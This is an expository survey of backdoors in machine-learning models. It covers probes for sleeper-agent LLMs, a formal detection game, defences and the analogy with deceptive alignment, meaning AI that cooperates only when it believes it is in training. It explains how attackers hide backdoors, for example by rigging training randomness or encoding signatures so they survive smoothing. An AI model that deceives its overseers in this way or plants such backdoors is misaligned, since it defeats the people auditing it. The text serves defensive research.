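A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used such probes to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their reported AUROC as above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers could train the probes on generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

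But these probes detect the internal state that a trigger produces and don't find the trigger itself, so they have nothing to detect if an auditor never submits it. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probing methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which auditors rarely have. A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger.

The 2024 result also came from models that the researchers had trained themselves, without trying to hide the backdoor from the probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

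*LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of models in which a trigger makes the output switch to another language, found an equally clear signal using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some of these features distinguish triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers had to know the trigger to choose them. Turning off some features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, suppressed the switch. For many of the best detectors, however, turning them off rarely stopped the change of language and turning them on rarely caused it, so a feature that reliably signals a trigger is not necessarily the one to disable.

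## Flagging a triggered input while the model runs

Some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient auditor who examines only the model, so Christiano and colleagues also give the defender a particular input. The defender has white-box access and must decide whether that input is a trigger.

Seeing the input before responding can help a defender even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove this for adversarial inputs to a model that the defender trained. In their task, each question is a point in a long calculation that has no shortcuts, and every valid answer lies further along. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until the model gets one wrong, then encrypt the question it failed on so that the question looks ordinary. A defender who can still compute after the question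 arrives can continue the calculation on the encrypted question, using roughly the square root of the computation spent on training. The task is artificial, and the proof needs several strong cryptographic assumptions.

### The game

Christiano and colleagues define a game over a class F of functions that map n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. The attacker knows the defender's method from the start.

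1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
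5. The defender reads the function's description, draws as many random inputs from D as they like, sees the function's answers, and then accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, which guessing achieves half the time. The defender also wins if they receive an f* that breaks the rules in step 3, so an attacker who can't find a suitable f* gains nothing. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

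In the bank example, D is the stream of loan applications and x* is one applicant whose answer Snoogle wants to change. Snoogle learns who the applicant is, then alters the classifier. This backdoor has only one guaranteed trigger, whereas the key holders in the earlier constructions could turn almost any input into a trigger. The game also doesn't require similar inputs to get similar answers, unlike defences that average a model's answers over small changes to the input.

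### Why chance picks the trigger

Suppose each function in F returns 1 on one special input and 0 on all others, and D is uniform. The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. The trigger is then almost certainly an input on which f returns 0, so f* must be the function that returns 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the output is 1, and for n = 20 this strategy fails about once in a million games.

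If the attacker sees x* before choosing f, they can pick the f whose special input is x* and an f* whose special input is a different, random input. Whatever the result of the coin flip, the defender sees a function with a random special input, together with an unrelated input, so even with unlimited time they can't do better than guessing.

The same thing happens if the attacker picks the trigger. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker could take any two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger, so nothing would mark either function as the original.

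The theorems below also cover only triggers drawn at random from D. They don't apply to Snoogle's cleaned profiles, which aren't random draws because they contain a signature or a secret shift. The bank could still catch the plain signature backdoor by running the backdoor's visible verifier, but it couldn't do this for an obfuscated backdoor.

### How much disagreement a defender can tolerate

If the defender has unlimited time, the best confidence they can achieve is

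max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of F and Θ hides a constant factor. The confidence approaches 1 if and only if ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class contains the rules that approve everyone whose income exceeds some cut-off. Some rule in this class approves any given applicant and another refuses them, but no rule approves an applicant who earns 30,000 and refuses one who earns 50,000, so the VC dimension is 1. For rules that compare a weighted sum of nine numerical fields with a cut-off, it is 10. For neural networks, according to ARC, it is similar to the number of parameters.

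To see why no defender can do better, suppose the attacker finds d inputs that the class can label in every way, labels them at random, and makes D uniform over them. If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can insert the backdoor by flipping only the label of x*. The result is another random labelling, as likely as the original, so the defender cannot tell which one it has. If ε is smaller, the attacker gives d − 1 of the inputs probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The backdoor is then possible only when the trigger is one of the d − 1 inputs, but any defender still loses at least (d − 1)ε/2 of the games.

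### Distil, repeat and vote

The defender's method is to predict what the original function would have answered, using only the function they received:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D with the received function's answers, where m is just above 1/(5ε).
2. Use these examples to predict the answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this r times with fresh examples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the majority disagrees with the received function.

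The proof uses a prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that learns from m examples and errs on a random input with probability at most d/m. For the nine-field loan rule, d = 10. If ε is 1 in 100,000, each prediction uses 20,000 examples and errs with probability at most 0.05%. If the function has a backdoor, a batch of 20,000 examples has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree. Most of the predictors therefore learn only from examples on which f and f* agree, so the backdoor does not influence them.

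With 2,000 votes, the proof guarantees at most 0.1% false alarms and just over 0.2% missed triggers. The defender wins at least 99.8% of games, and no method can guarantee more than 99.996%. Triggers are as common as ordinary inputs in the game, but they would be less common at a bank. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 1,000 out of a million honest applications.

Larger batches would make each prediction more accurate on clean functions, but would also make the predictors more likely to learn the backdoor. If ε were 1 in 100, the proof would no longer guarantee anything better than guessing for this class.

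The proof requires f to belong to F, but it does not require f* to. Snoogle could therefore write the backdoored classifier as any program, even an obfuscated one, and the defence would still work as long as the honest classifier is a nine-field rule and the trigger is random.

Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does not train new models. The defender picks a random function from F, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the received one, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. This defence tolerates less disagreement than the one that trains new models, but only by a logarithmic factor.

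For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the proof guarantees 90% confidence only if ε is below about 7 in a trillion. A backdoor with a single trigger could easily meet this condition, but one that responds to a common phrase might not. ARC notes that such bounds are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks. Because the defence relies on learning, it should do better than its guarantee wherever learning works better than these bounds predict.

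### What reading the weights adds

An auditor with black-box access and a supply of ordinary inputs could run the voting defence, because it needs only random inputs, the function's outputs on them, and its output on the suspicious input. The limit of (d − 1)ε/2 applies even to defenders who read the weights, so with unlimited time, white-box access can reduce the worst-case failure rate by at most a constant factor, about 33 for the nine-field rule.

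But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. They compare this with *efficient PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability*, which requires a polynomial-time algorithm that can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples of it.

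Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable, and this result needs no cryptographic assumption. The defender replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learner. The nine-field rules are an example, since linear programming can learn them.

The converse is false, at least in the random oracle model, an idealized setting in which all programs can consult the same random function. A class of 2ⁿ random functions is a counterexample. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no suitable f* and the defender can accept every input. The proof carries over to ordinary computation only if the functions can use an exponentially large lookup table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions would give a counterexample without such a table.

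They also alter this class so that the attacker always has a suitable f*. Each description now includes one exceptional input and its answer, so a defender who reads it can almost always detect a trigger by checking whether the suspicious input is the exception. An efficient auditor limited to queries would see answers that look like coin tosses, and could only guess whether someone had changed one of them.

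### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Decision trees are a less contrived example. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender counts how many different bits the tree tested on the suspicious input and rejects the input if there were too many.

Suppose inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is below 1 in 10 billion. The defender rejects any input on which the tree examines 17 or more bits. Each leaf that deep receives at most 1 in 131,072 inputs, so all such leaves together receive less than 0.8% of inputs, and false alarms are rare.

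The trigger is random too, so the original tree almost always examines at most 16 bits of it. If the backdoored tree also examined at most 16, the two trees together would examine at most 32 bits, and they would disagree on every input that matched the trigger on those bits. Such inputs make up at least 1 in 2³² of all inputs, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, which exceeds ε. The backdoored tree must therefore examine at least 17 bits of the trigger, and the defender rejects that input.

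This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm. However, the proof requires the input bits to be independent, and the fields of a loan application are not independent.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if, like this one, it exploits how the function arrives at its answer. Extending the idea to logical formulas is harder. A defender might watch the gates of a formula and flag any input that produces a rare pattern, but Thomas Read found a counterexample. The original formula is "xₙ AND xₙ₋₁", and the backdoored one differs only on the input 11…10. The backdoored formula nests its operations so that, on random inputs, every gate sees every possible pattern at least one time in eight. An equivalent formula gives the backdoor away:

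(x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁).

Only 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs makes the first bracket true, and the trigger is one of the inputs that do. A defender may therefore have to rewrite a formula before monitoring it. It is not known whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable. They are not efficiently learnable if computing discrete cube roots, a number-theoretic problem, is hard.

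### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, the attacker wins if one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key K. Puncturing K at an input x* produces a new key that computes the function on every other input but reveals nothing useful about the output on x*.

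The original circuit is an obfuscated program that contains K. The backdoored one is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and, written in separately, the wrong answer for x*. The proof compares both with a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*:

1. The third program computes the same function as the original, so once both are padded to the same size, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
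2. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the correct answer on x* looks like a coin toss. Replacing it with the opposite answer therefore makes no difference that an efficient defender could notice.

The original and backdoored circuits differ on one input out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game by voting. Efficient defenders fail only because they can't learn a pseudorandom function. A loan classifier's answers, by contrast, follow patterns that another model can learn. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but not one that works for loan classifiers.

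The attacker must also be able to write the circuit directly. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can only mislabel training data, so the model must learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from the labels alone. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's training and recover a good approximation of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training can't install it either.

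Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When recovering the secret required solving a problem related to learning with errors, both stayed at chance. But the defender in this argument already has labelled examples of triggers, which a bank lacks when it receives its first triggered application.

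### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues devised the game partly to study deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates when subtle cues suggest it is in training but not when those cues are missing. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a system that always cooperates, f* is the deceptive system, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. Ordinary training takes the adversary's place in the game, since no attacker chooses f*.

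ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough for the statistical theorem to apply. If the two systems disagreed much more often than 1/d, the disagreements would keep appearing during training, which would remove the deceptive behavior. The argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The voting defence probably wouldn't work against a deceptive system, though. It works because small random samples tend to miss a random trigger, whereas a deceptive system's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. Training new models to imitate the system could also produce deception again, for the same reasons as the first time. ARC has similar doubts about other methods that favour "normal" functions, since they might favour deceptive strategies too.

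Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A defender might be able to spot the reasoning a system uses to decide whether it is in training, if that reasoning has an unusual effect on triggers but not on most other inputs. So far they have few examples of such defences, and counting the questions in a decision tree is much simpler than interpreting a neural network.

They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuit, but trained networks are already hard to read. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew K could compute the correct answer and compare it with the one received. In a talk on these results, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) suggests studying the training data and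 the model during training to see when a backdoor appears. ARC proposes variants of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or the attacker's chosen trigger must meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

A complete record of training would be enormous, so Eric Neyman of ARC has asked whether a short summary would suffice. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson considers a model of n bits computed from about n² bits of training data and random numbers. Some facts about the model may be easy to compute from the full record but not from the model alone. The question is whether there is always a summary of roughly n bits that is easy to compute and keeps those facts easy to compute.

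Aaronson offers a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. The record is a long integer x, the model is the remainder of bˣ after division by N, and the facts of interest are the remainders of cˣ for other numbers c. A short summary of x that makes these easy to compute exists, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently without factoring N. If the example is right, an auditor would sometimes have to keep the whole record.

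## Removing or preventing a backdoor without detecting it

A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely by removing or preventing any backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper's co-author Or Zamir compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The bank can try this while Snoogle trains the classifier, before putting it into service, or each time an application arrives.

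### Proving that training was honest

A cryptographic proof of computation lets one party show that a given program, run on given inputs, produces a given output. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. If the bank specifies the training algorithm and the data, Snoogle could deliver such a proof with the weights.

Such a proof would not rule out the Fourier backdoor. Training also uses random numbers, and if Snoogle picks them, the proof shows only that some choice of random numbers leads from the bank's data to these weights. Snoogle can choose the random weights it wants first and then work out which random numbers produce them. A standard way to draw a Gaussian weight is to take a random number u between 0 and 1 and find the value below which a fraction u of the normal distribution lies. If Snoogle wants a weight of 0.5, it reports u = 0.691. It can do this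 for every coordinate of its pancake vectors and then follow the prescribed algorithm exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor remains undetectable even if the trainer reveals the random numbers and the bank inspects them.

They suggest three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it sampled them properly, or a group of servers that includes at least one honest one can draw them jointly. The bank and Snoogle could also toss coins together:

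1. The bank picks a random string and sends Snoogle a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope.
2. Snoogle announces a string of its own.
3. The bank opens the commitment, and they combine the strings by writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 wherever they agree.

If the bank chose 1011 and Snoogle 0110, the result is 1101. Snoogle had to choose without knowing the bank's string, and the bank could not change its string afterwards, so the result is random if either of them was honest. If Snoogle sent the commitment instead, it would learn the result first and could refuse to reveal its string if it disliked the result. Even refusing would hardly help it plant pancakes, because a fresh set of Gaussian vectors almost never fits a key chosen in advance.

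Once Snoogle can't choose the random numbers, the first-layer vectors are ordinary Gaussian vectors and Snoogle has no key. The same remedy works for Bogdanov and colleagues' deep networks, where keys still exist but Snoogle can't efficiently find one. Both constructions freeze the first layer, so the bank can check that layer by comparing it with the agreed numbers. The bank needs a proof only for the layers that Snoogle trained.

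### Buying expertise as well as computing

A bank without machine-learning staff cannot prescribe a training algorithm, so Snoogle designs both the network and the training method. A proof of correct training would then show only that Snoogle ran its own algorithm. If the last step of that algorithm adds a signature verifier as a backdoor, the proof is still valid, even when all the random choices are honest. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

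*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, describes two ways to enforce honest training. In the first, an honest party provides the randomness, and the supplier gives a short proof that it followed the training procedure, which reveals nothing else about the computation. In the second, the client and the supplier train the model through secure two-party computation, which keeps the client's data private and prevents the supplier from departing from the agreed procedure. Neither method stops a dishonest party from contributing false data. An honest algorithm can learn a backdoor from poisoned examples, so the client also has to control the training data or trust whoever does.

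These methods also require a lot of computation. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that producing a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and hoped that the technology would mature. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann described the cryptography as heavyweight and said that making it efficient for models as large as today's would take further practical work. The bank, which outsourced the training because it lacked computing power, would have to pay for the proof as well as the training.

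### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Without a proof, the bank can train the delivered classifier a little further on its own data, hoping to disrupt any backdoor. This fine-tuning has to take much less work than training from scratch. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, it weakened their backdoor in image classifiers, but too inconsistently to serve as a defence on its own.

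Fine-tuning normally uses gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's error, and then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can turn any network N into a network N′ that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. N′ has one more layer than N and is about three times as large.

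The construction places three copies of N side by side and adds a unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, the new unit outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one vote, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to the voting unit don't affect the output either, because its inputs always add up to 0 or 3 and its threshold can be anywhere between those values. Since no small change to a single weight affects the output on any input, every derivative is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

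However, the proof depends mostly on the assumption that every unit is a threshold unit, which outputs only 0 or 1. If such a unit's weighted inputs add up to 2.3 and its threshold is 2, changing a weight by 0.001 leaves its output at 1. Even a single copy of N therefore has zero gradient, except when some unit's sum is exactly at its threshold, and the other two copies only handle those exceptions. For the same reason, nobody could have trained N by gradient descent in the first place.

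The argument fails for networks with numerical outputs. Suppose the three copies use ordinary ReLUs and the last layer outputs their median. If all three output 0.8 and one drops to 0.7, the median is still 0.8. But gradient descent can change all three copies at once, and if they all drop to 0.7, so does the median. The network is therefore not immune, even though the derivative for each weight on its own is zero. This is possible because the median is not differentiable where its inputs are equal.

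A supplier could keep a hard threshold in the voting unit alone, which would again make every gradient zero. But if a bank ran one step of fine-tuning and saw that no weight had moved, it would know the network was unusual. It could then remove the voting unit and fine-tune one of the copies.

The signature backdoor resists fine-tuning for a better reason, which also applies to ReLU networks. The bank can't produce a valid signature, so all its fine-tuning examples fail the check. If the verifier ends in a ReLU whose input is negative whenever the check fails, its output and gradient are zero on every example, so fine-tuning updates the classifier but leaves the verifier unchanged.

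This protection covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. Fine-tuning often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the data would keep restoring the classifier's weights but not the verifier's. Suppose a gate in the verifier adds two bits and fires if the total exceeds 1.5. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.1% and leaves the threshold unchanged, the gate stops working after about 290 steps. Weight decay might therefore disable a signature backdoor that ordinary gradient steps would leave intact, though Goldwasser and colleagues do not analyse this case.

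### Averaging over noisy inputs

The bank can also leave the classifier unchanged but use it differently. In randomized smoothing, the bank makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy, and averages the answers. A trigger that works only at one precise point should then lose its effect.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this defence for a model h whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

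h̃(x) = E[h(x + e)],

where every coordinate of e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If two inputs are close together compared with σ, their noisy copies have nearly the same distribution, so h̃ gives them nearly the same output. This holds for every h, including one that an attacker designed. A trigger of length 0.1σ can change the smoothed output by at most 0.08, but one of length σ can change it by up to 0.77.

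The smoothed model also has to remain accurate, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true answers and the distribution of inputs vary smoothly on the scale of σ. If the bank doubts this assumption, it can measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own data. Smoothing takes little computation, since a hundred queries are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.1.

A related theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter covers classifiers that take a majority vote over the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann give the radius within which the vote cannot change as

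R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, R is about 0.64. If they split evenly, R is zero. To remove a backdoor, R must exceed the length of the trigger, so the bank needs an upper bound on that length.

Because the Fourier backdoor's trigger is long, smoothing would remove everything else the network had learned along with the backdoor. Suppose the network has 64 inputs and the key has length 6.3. Even if 99% of the noisy copies agreed, σ would have to be at least 2.7 for R to reach 6.3. Noise of that size shifts the phase of a typical cosine feature by about 22 cycles, which makes the phases of a noisy copy's features essentially random. The vote would then split almost evenly and give no information about the applicant.

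Signature triggers are more fragile, because a small amount of noise corrupts the low-order digits that contain the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects smoothing can store the signature in an error-correcting code. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has room for 294 copies of a 512-bit signature. If noise flipped 35% of the stored bits, the verifier could still recover the whole signature more than 99.99% of the time by majority vote over the copies of each bit. The bank could add more noise, which would reduce accuracy somewhat, and the attacker could respond with a larger trigger.

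An attacker who wants to change the answer for one particular customer can respond more simply by making the model wrong throughout a neighbourhood of that customer's data, as Alam and Saalmann note. All the noisy copies then get the wrong answer too. The neighbourhood can be such a small part of the input distribution that the bank's accuracy test doesn't detect the errors.

### Asking the model about other inputs

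Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) by querying the model across its entire input range and using the results to work out the answer for the suspicious input. The method relies on random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s that turns a question about one input into questions about random ones.

Suppose a model M is meant to compute f(x), the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. An attacker has made it wrong on 10% of inputs, including x = 20. To find f(20), the bank picks a random number u and computes M(u) + M(20 − u). If u = 63, then 20 − u is −43, which has remainder 58. The correct values are f(63) = 37 and f(58) = 2, which sum to 39, the value of f(20).

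Taken separately, 63 and 58 are each uniformly random, so each of the two queries gets a wrong answer at most 10% of the time. The sum is therefore correct at least 80% of the time, wherever the attacker placed the errors. The bank repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result.

Real quantities, such as income, do not wrap around in this way. The point x* − u may lie outside the range of valid applications, where nobody has tested the model and Snoogle could make it do anything. Both queries have to look like random valid inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this when valid inputs are uniformly distributed over a bounded convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

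The procedure first draws a point x uniformly at random from the region. It then draws a second point x′ on the line segment that starts at the suspicious input x*, passes through x and ends at the edge of the region. If the segment has length t and there are n input coordinates, the distance r from x* to x′ must have density nrⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ for x′ to be uniformly distributed over the region too. Picking x′ uniformly along the segment would put too many points near x*. In a ten-dimensional ball centred at x*, half of the points would lie within half the radius, where less than 0.1% of the ball's volume is.

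### A worked example

Suppose a credit score is a linear function of an applicant's data, and the correct score for x* is 600. Snoogle's model returns 850 because x* contains a trigger. Along any straight line, a linear function rises or falls at a constant rate, so the bank can extrapolate from two other points back to x*. If the points lie at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate is

(r · M(x′) − r′ · M(x)) / (r − r′).

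The bank does this along three random lines.

| Line | r | M(x) | r′ | M(x′) | Estimate for x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 640 | 0.5 | 625 | 600 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 573 | 0.6 | 582 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 614 | 0.9 | 850 | −212 |

On the third line, the second query happened to be another input for which the model gives a false score, so that estimate is far off. The median of the three estimates is still 600. The bank never used the model's answer for x*, and it doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor.

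Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If M(x′) on the first line were 626 instead of 625, the estimate would rise by 2.7 points. The magnification is greater in higher dimensions, because random points tend to lie near the edge of the region, which makes r and r′ almost equal. To guarantee an answer within δ of the correct one, the theorem requires the model's answers to be within δ/(20n) of the true labels, and those labels to be equally close to a linear function. Each condition may fail on at most 1% of inputs. With nine input fields, guaranteeing an answer within 18 points of the correct one requires a model that is accurate to within 0.1 points on at least 99% of inputs.

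The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n. For a security parameter s, the published algorithm makes up to 640s queries, and its probability of failure is negligible in s. But with only nine fields, the bank could easily fit a linear function to its own records and would not need Snoogle's model. The method saves more labelled data when a linear model has a million inputs, because learning such a model takes on the order of a million labelled examples. However, the required accuracy for that model is δ/20,000,000.

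A refined version reduces the magnification from about n to n^0.9, or from a million to roughly 250,000 here, ignoring constants. It also prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer, whereas the basic version lets the attacker control where the answer falls in the permitted range. But the refined version needs some clean labelled data, and any noise in the true labels must be independent of the attacker.

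The method extends to polynomials of degree d by querying d + 1 points on each line. The error bound then grows to about (nd²)^d.

### Rebuilding a classifier from clean data

For classifiers whose inputs are strings of n bits, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues go further and build a complete replacement model. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of selected bits. They assume that the correct function is "τ-heavy", meaning that every nonzero weight in the sum is at least τ in absolute value. Decision trees that test only a few bits on any input have this property.

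The bank proceeds in three steps:

1. It uses a standard query algorithm, due to Goldreich and Levin, to list the parities that have large weights in the suspect model.
2. It discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from its own clean data.
3. It adds up the listed parities with their new weights and uses the sign of the result as its classifier.

A backdoor can't influence the list if the model is accurate enough. Under the theorem's conditions, no weight in the model differs from the correct one by more than τ/3. Every parity that belongs in the function therefore has weight at least 2τ/3 in the model, and every other parity has weight at most τ/3. The query algorithm separates the two groups, so it produces the same list for every sufficiently accurate model, except with negligible probability. The rest of the replacement comes from clean data.

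This can greatly reduce computation. For decision trees of depth log₂ n, the known method for learning from random examples takes roughly n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. With queries to an accurate model, the bank needs only polynomial time. But the model must again be extremely accurate, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For trees of depth 3, τ is ¼ and the limit is 1 error in 2,304 inputs. For n = 1,024 and depth 10, the limit is about 1 in 38 million, and the bank would need tens of millions of labelled examples to check that the model meets it.

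### What the guarantee assumes

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define secure mitigation relative to a clean distribution of models that the defender fixes in advance. This distribution may depend on the true labels but not on the delivered model. A mitigation is secure if, for every sufficiently accurate delivered model, its output is accurate and has essentially the clean distribution. In the linear case, "essentially" means that the answers agree to within δ. For the rebuilt classifier, it means that the total variation distance is negligible.

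The definition treats every accurate model that an adversary might choose as potentially backdoored. It therefore covers backdoors based on signature checks, obfuscated circuits and pancakes, and the guarantees don't rest on any cryptographic assumption. All the methods are black-box, so the bank never reads the weights. It can test the model's accuracy, but it generally has to assume that the correct answers follow a certain type of function, such as a linear one.

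The attacker may also choose the suspicious input after seeing how the model behaves. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker picks the distribution and the trigger is drawn at random. Here the attacker picks the input but does not control the distribution, which is closer to the situation of a bank whose customers can buy cleaned profiles.

Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. A result by Feldman implies that if the input distribution can be anything, queries to a model cannot make learning substantially faster than random labelled examples do, even if the model answers every query correctly. Queries don't help with a completely unstructured function either, since the answer for one input gives no information about any other. The theorems therefore assume uniformly distributed inputs, but real loan applications cluster around typical incomes and ages. If a bank queried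 Snoogle's model at uniformly random points, most of the queries would describe applicants who don't exist, and the model's accuracy on real customers is little evidence that its answers there are correct.

Natural language is even further from meeting these conditions. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether it is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. This kind of defence would have to turn a prompt into several random-looking prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original.

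### When a better answer also exposes the trigger

If the bank can compute a trustworthy answer for an application, it can compare this answer with Snoogle's. In the worked example, the bank's estimate is 600 and the model outputs 850, so the bank has good reason to flag the application. The discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, since models without backdoors also make mistakes.

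Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study how detection and mitigation are related. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model and an attacker responds with inputs meant to make it fail. A detection defence must flag the inputs that the model gets wrong, while a mitigation defence may instead answer them correctly itself. Both must accept nearly all ordinary inputs.

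For classification, a defence that detects bad inputs provably exists exactly when a defence that mitigates them does. A defender who can detect bad inputs can mitigate them by returning the model's answer with a warning where necessary, since the definition of mitigation allows the defender to flag an input instead of answering it. A defender who can mitigate bad inputs can detect them by comparing the model's answer with the mitigated one.

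The comparison fails for generative models because two good models will usually write different replies to the same prompt, so a difference is not evidence of an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. It resembles the long encrypted calculation in Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss's paper, except that the number of training examples, rather than computing time, limits how far a model can get. After training on K examples, a defender needs only about √K fresh ones to answer the attacker's questions. A detector fails even with any polynomial number of fresh examples, because encryption makes the hard questions look like ordinary ones. The proof assumes several advanced forms of encryption, signatures and proof systems, and the task is artificial.

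They also warn that their equivalence between detection and mitigation for classification may not carry over to backdoors, where the trainer is the adversary. A mitigation that is secure against dishonest trainers still lets the bank detect triggers, by comparing the mitigated answers with the original model's. Detection is less help with mitigation, because a bank that only detects a trigger can refuse the application but still doesn't know the right decision.

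## What the results mean for audits, certification and red-teaming

Unlike a bank that corrects Snoogle's answers, auditors and regulators usually need to decide whether a classifier has a backdoor. They may want to certify that a model is robust to small input changes, or to report that a red team tried and failed to make it misbehave. Undetectable backdoors limit what either statement can establish.

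### Certifying that a model is robust

Suppose a training method always returns perfectly robust classifiers, in which no small change to an input alters the answer. A certifier C is an efficient algorithm that examines a classifier and accepts or rejects it. If the training method has an undetectable backdoor, then

Pr[C accepts h₁] ≥ Pr[C accepts h₀] − ε,

where h₀ is an honest classifier, h₁ is a backdoored one and ε is negligible. Otherwise C would itself be a successful distinguisher. A certifier that accepts 99% of the honest classifiers therefore accepts about 99% of the backdoored ones too, even though every input to those has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would apply to robust training methods that nobody has invented yet.

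The argument depends on an undetectable backdoor for a method that produces robust classifiers. If the certifier can only query the model, the signature backdoor is enough, because an attacker can add it to any classifier. If the certifier can read the weights, the obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues is enough, but only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their models.

The Fourier backdoor is a less convincing example because the honest networks are also not robust to changes as large as its trigger. A certifier would be right to reject both the honest and the backdoored networks.

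A certifier can avoid issuing false certificates by rejecting many honest models. If it accepts at most 1% of backdoored classifiers, the inequality implies that it accepts at most about 1% of honest ones. The bank can tolerate this if it can choose a different kind of model, but the certifier is useless for the original kind.

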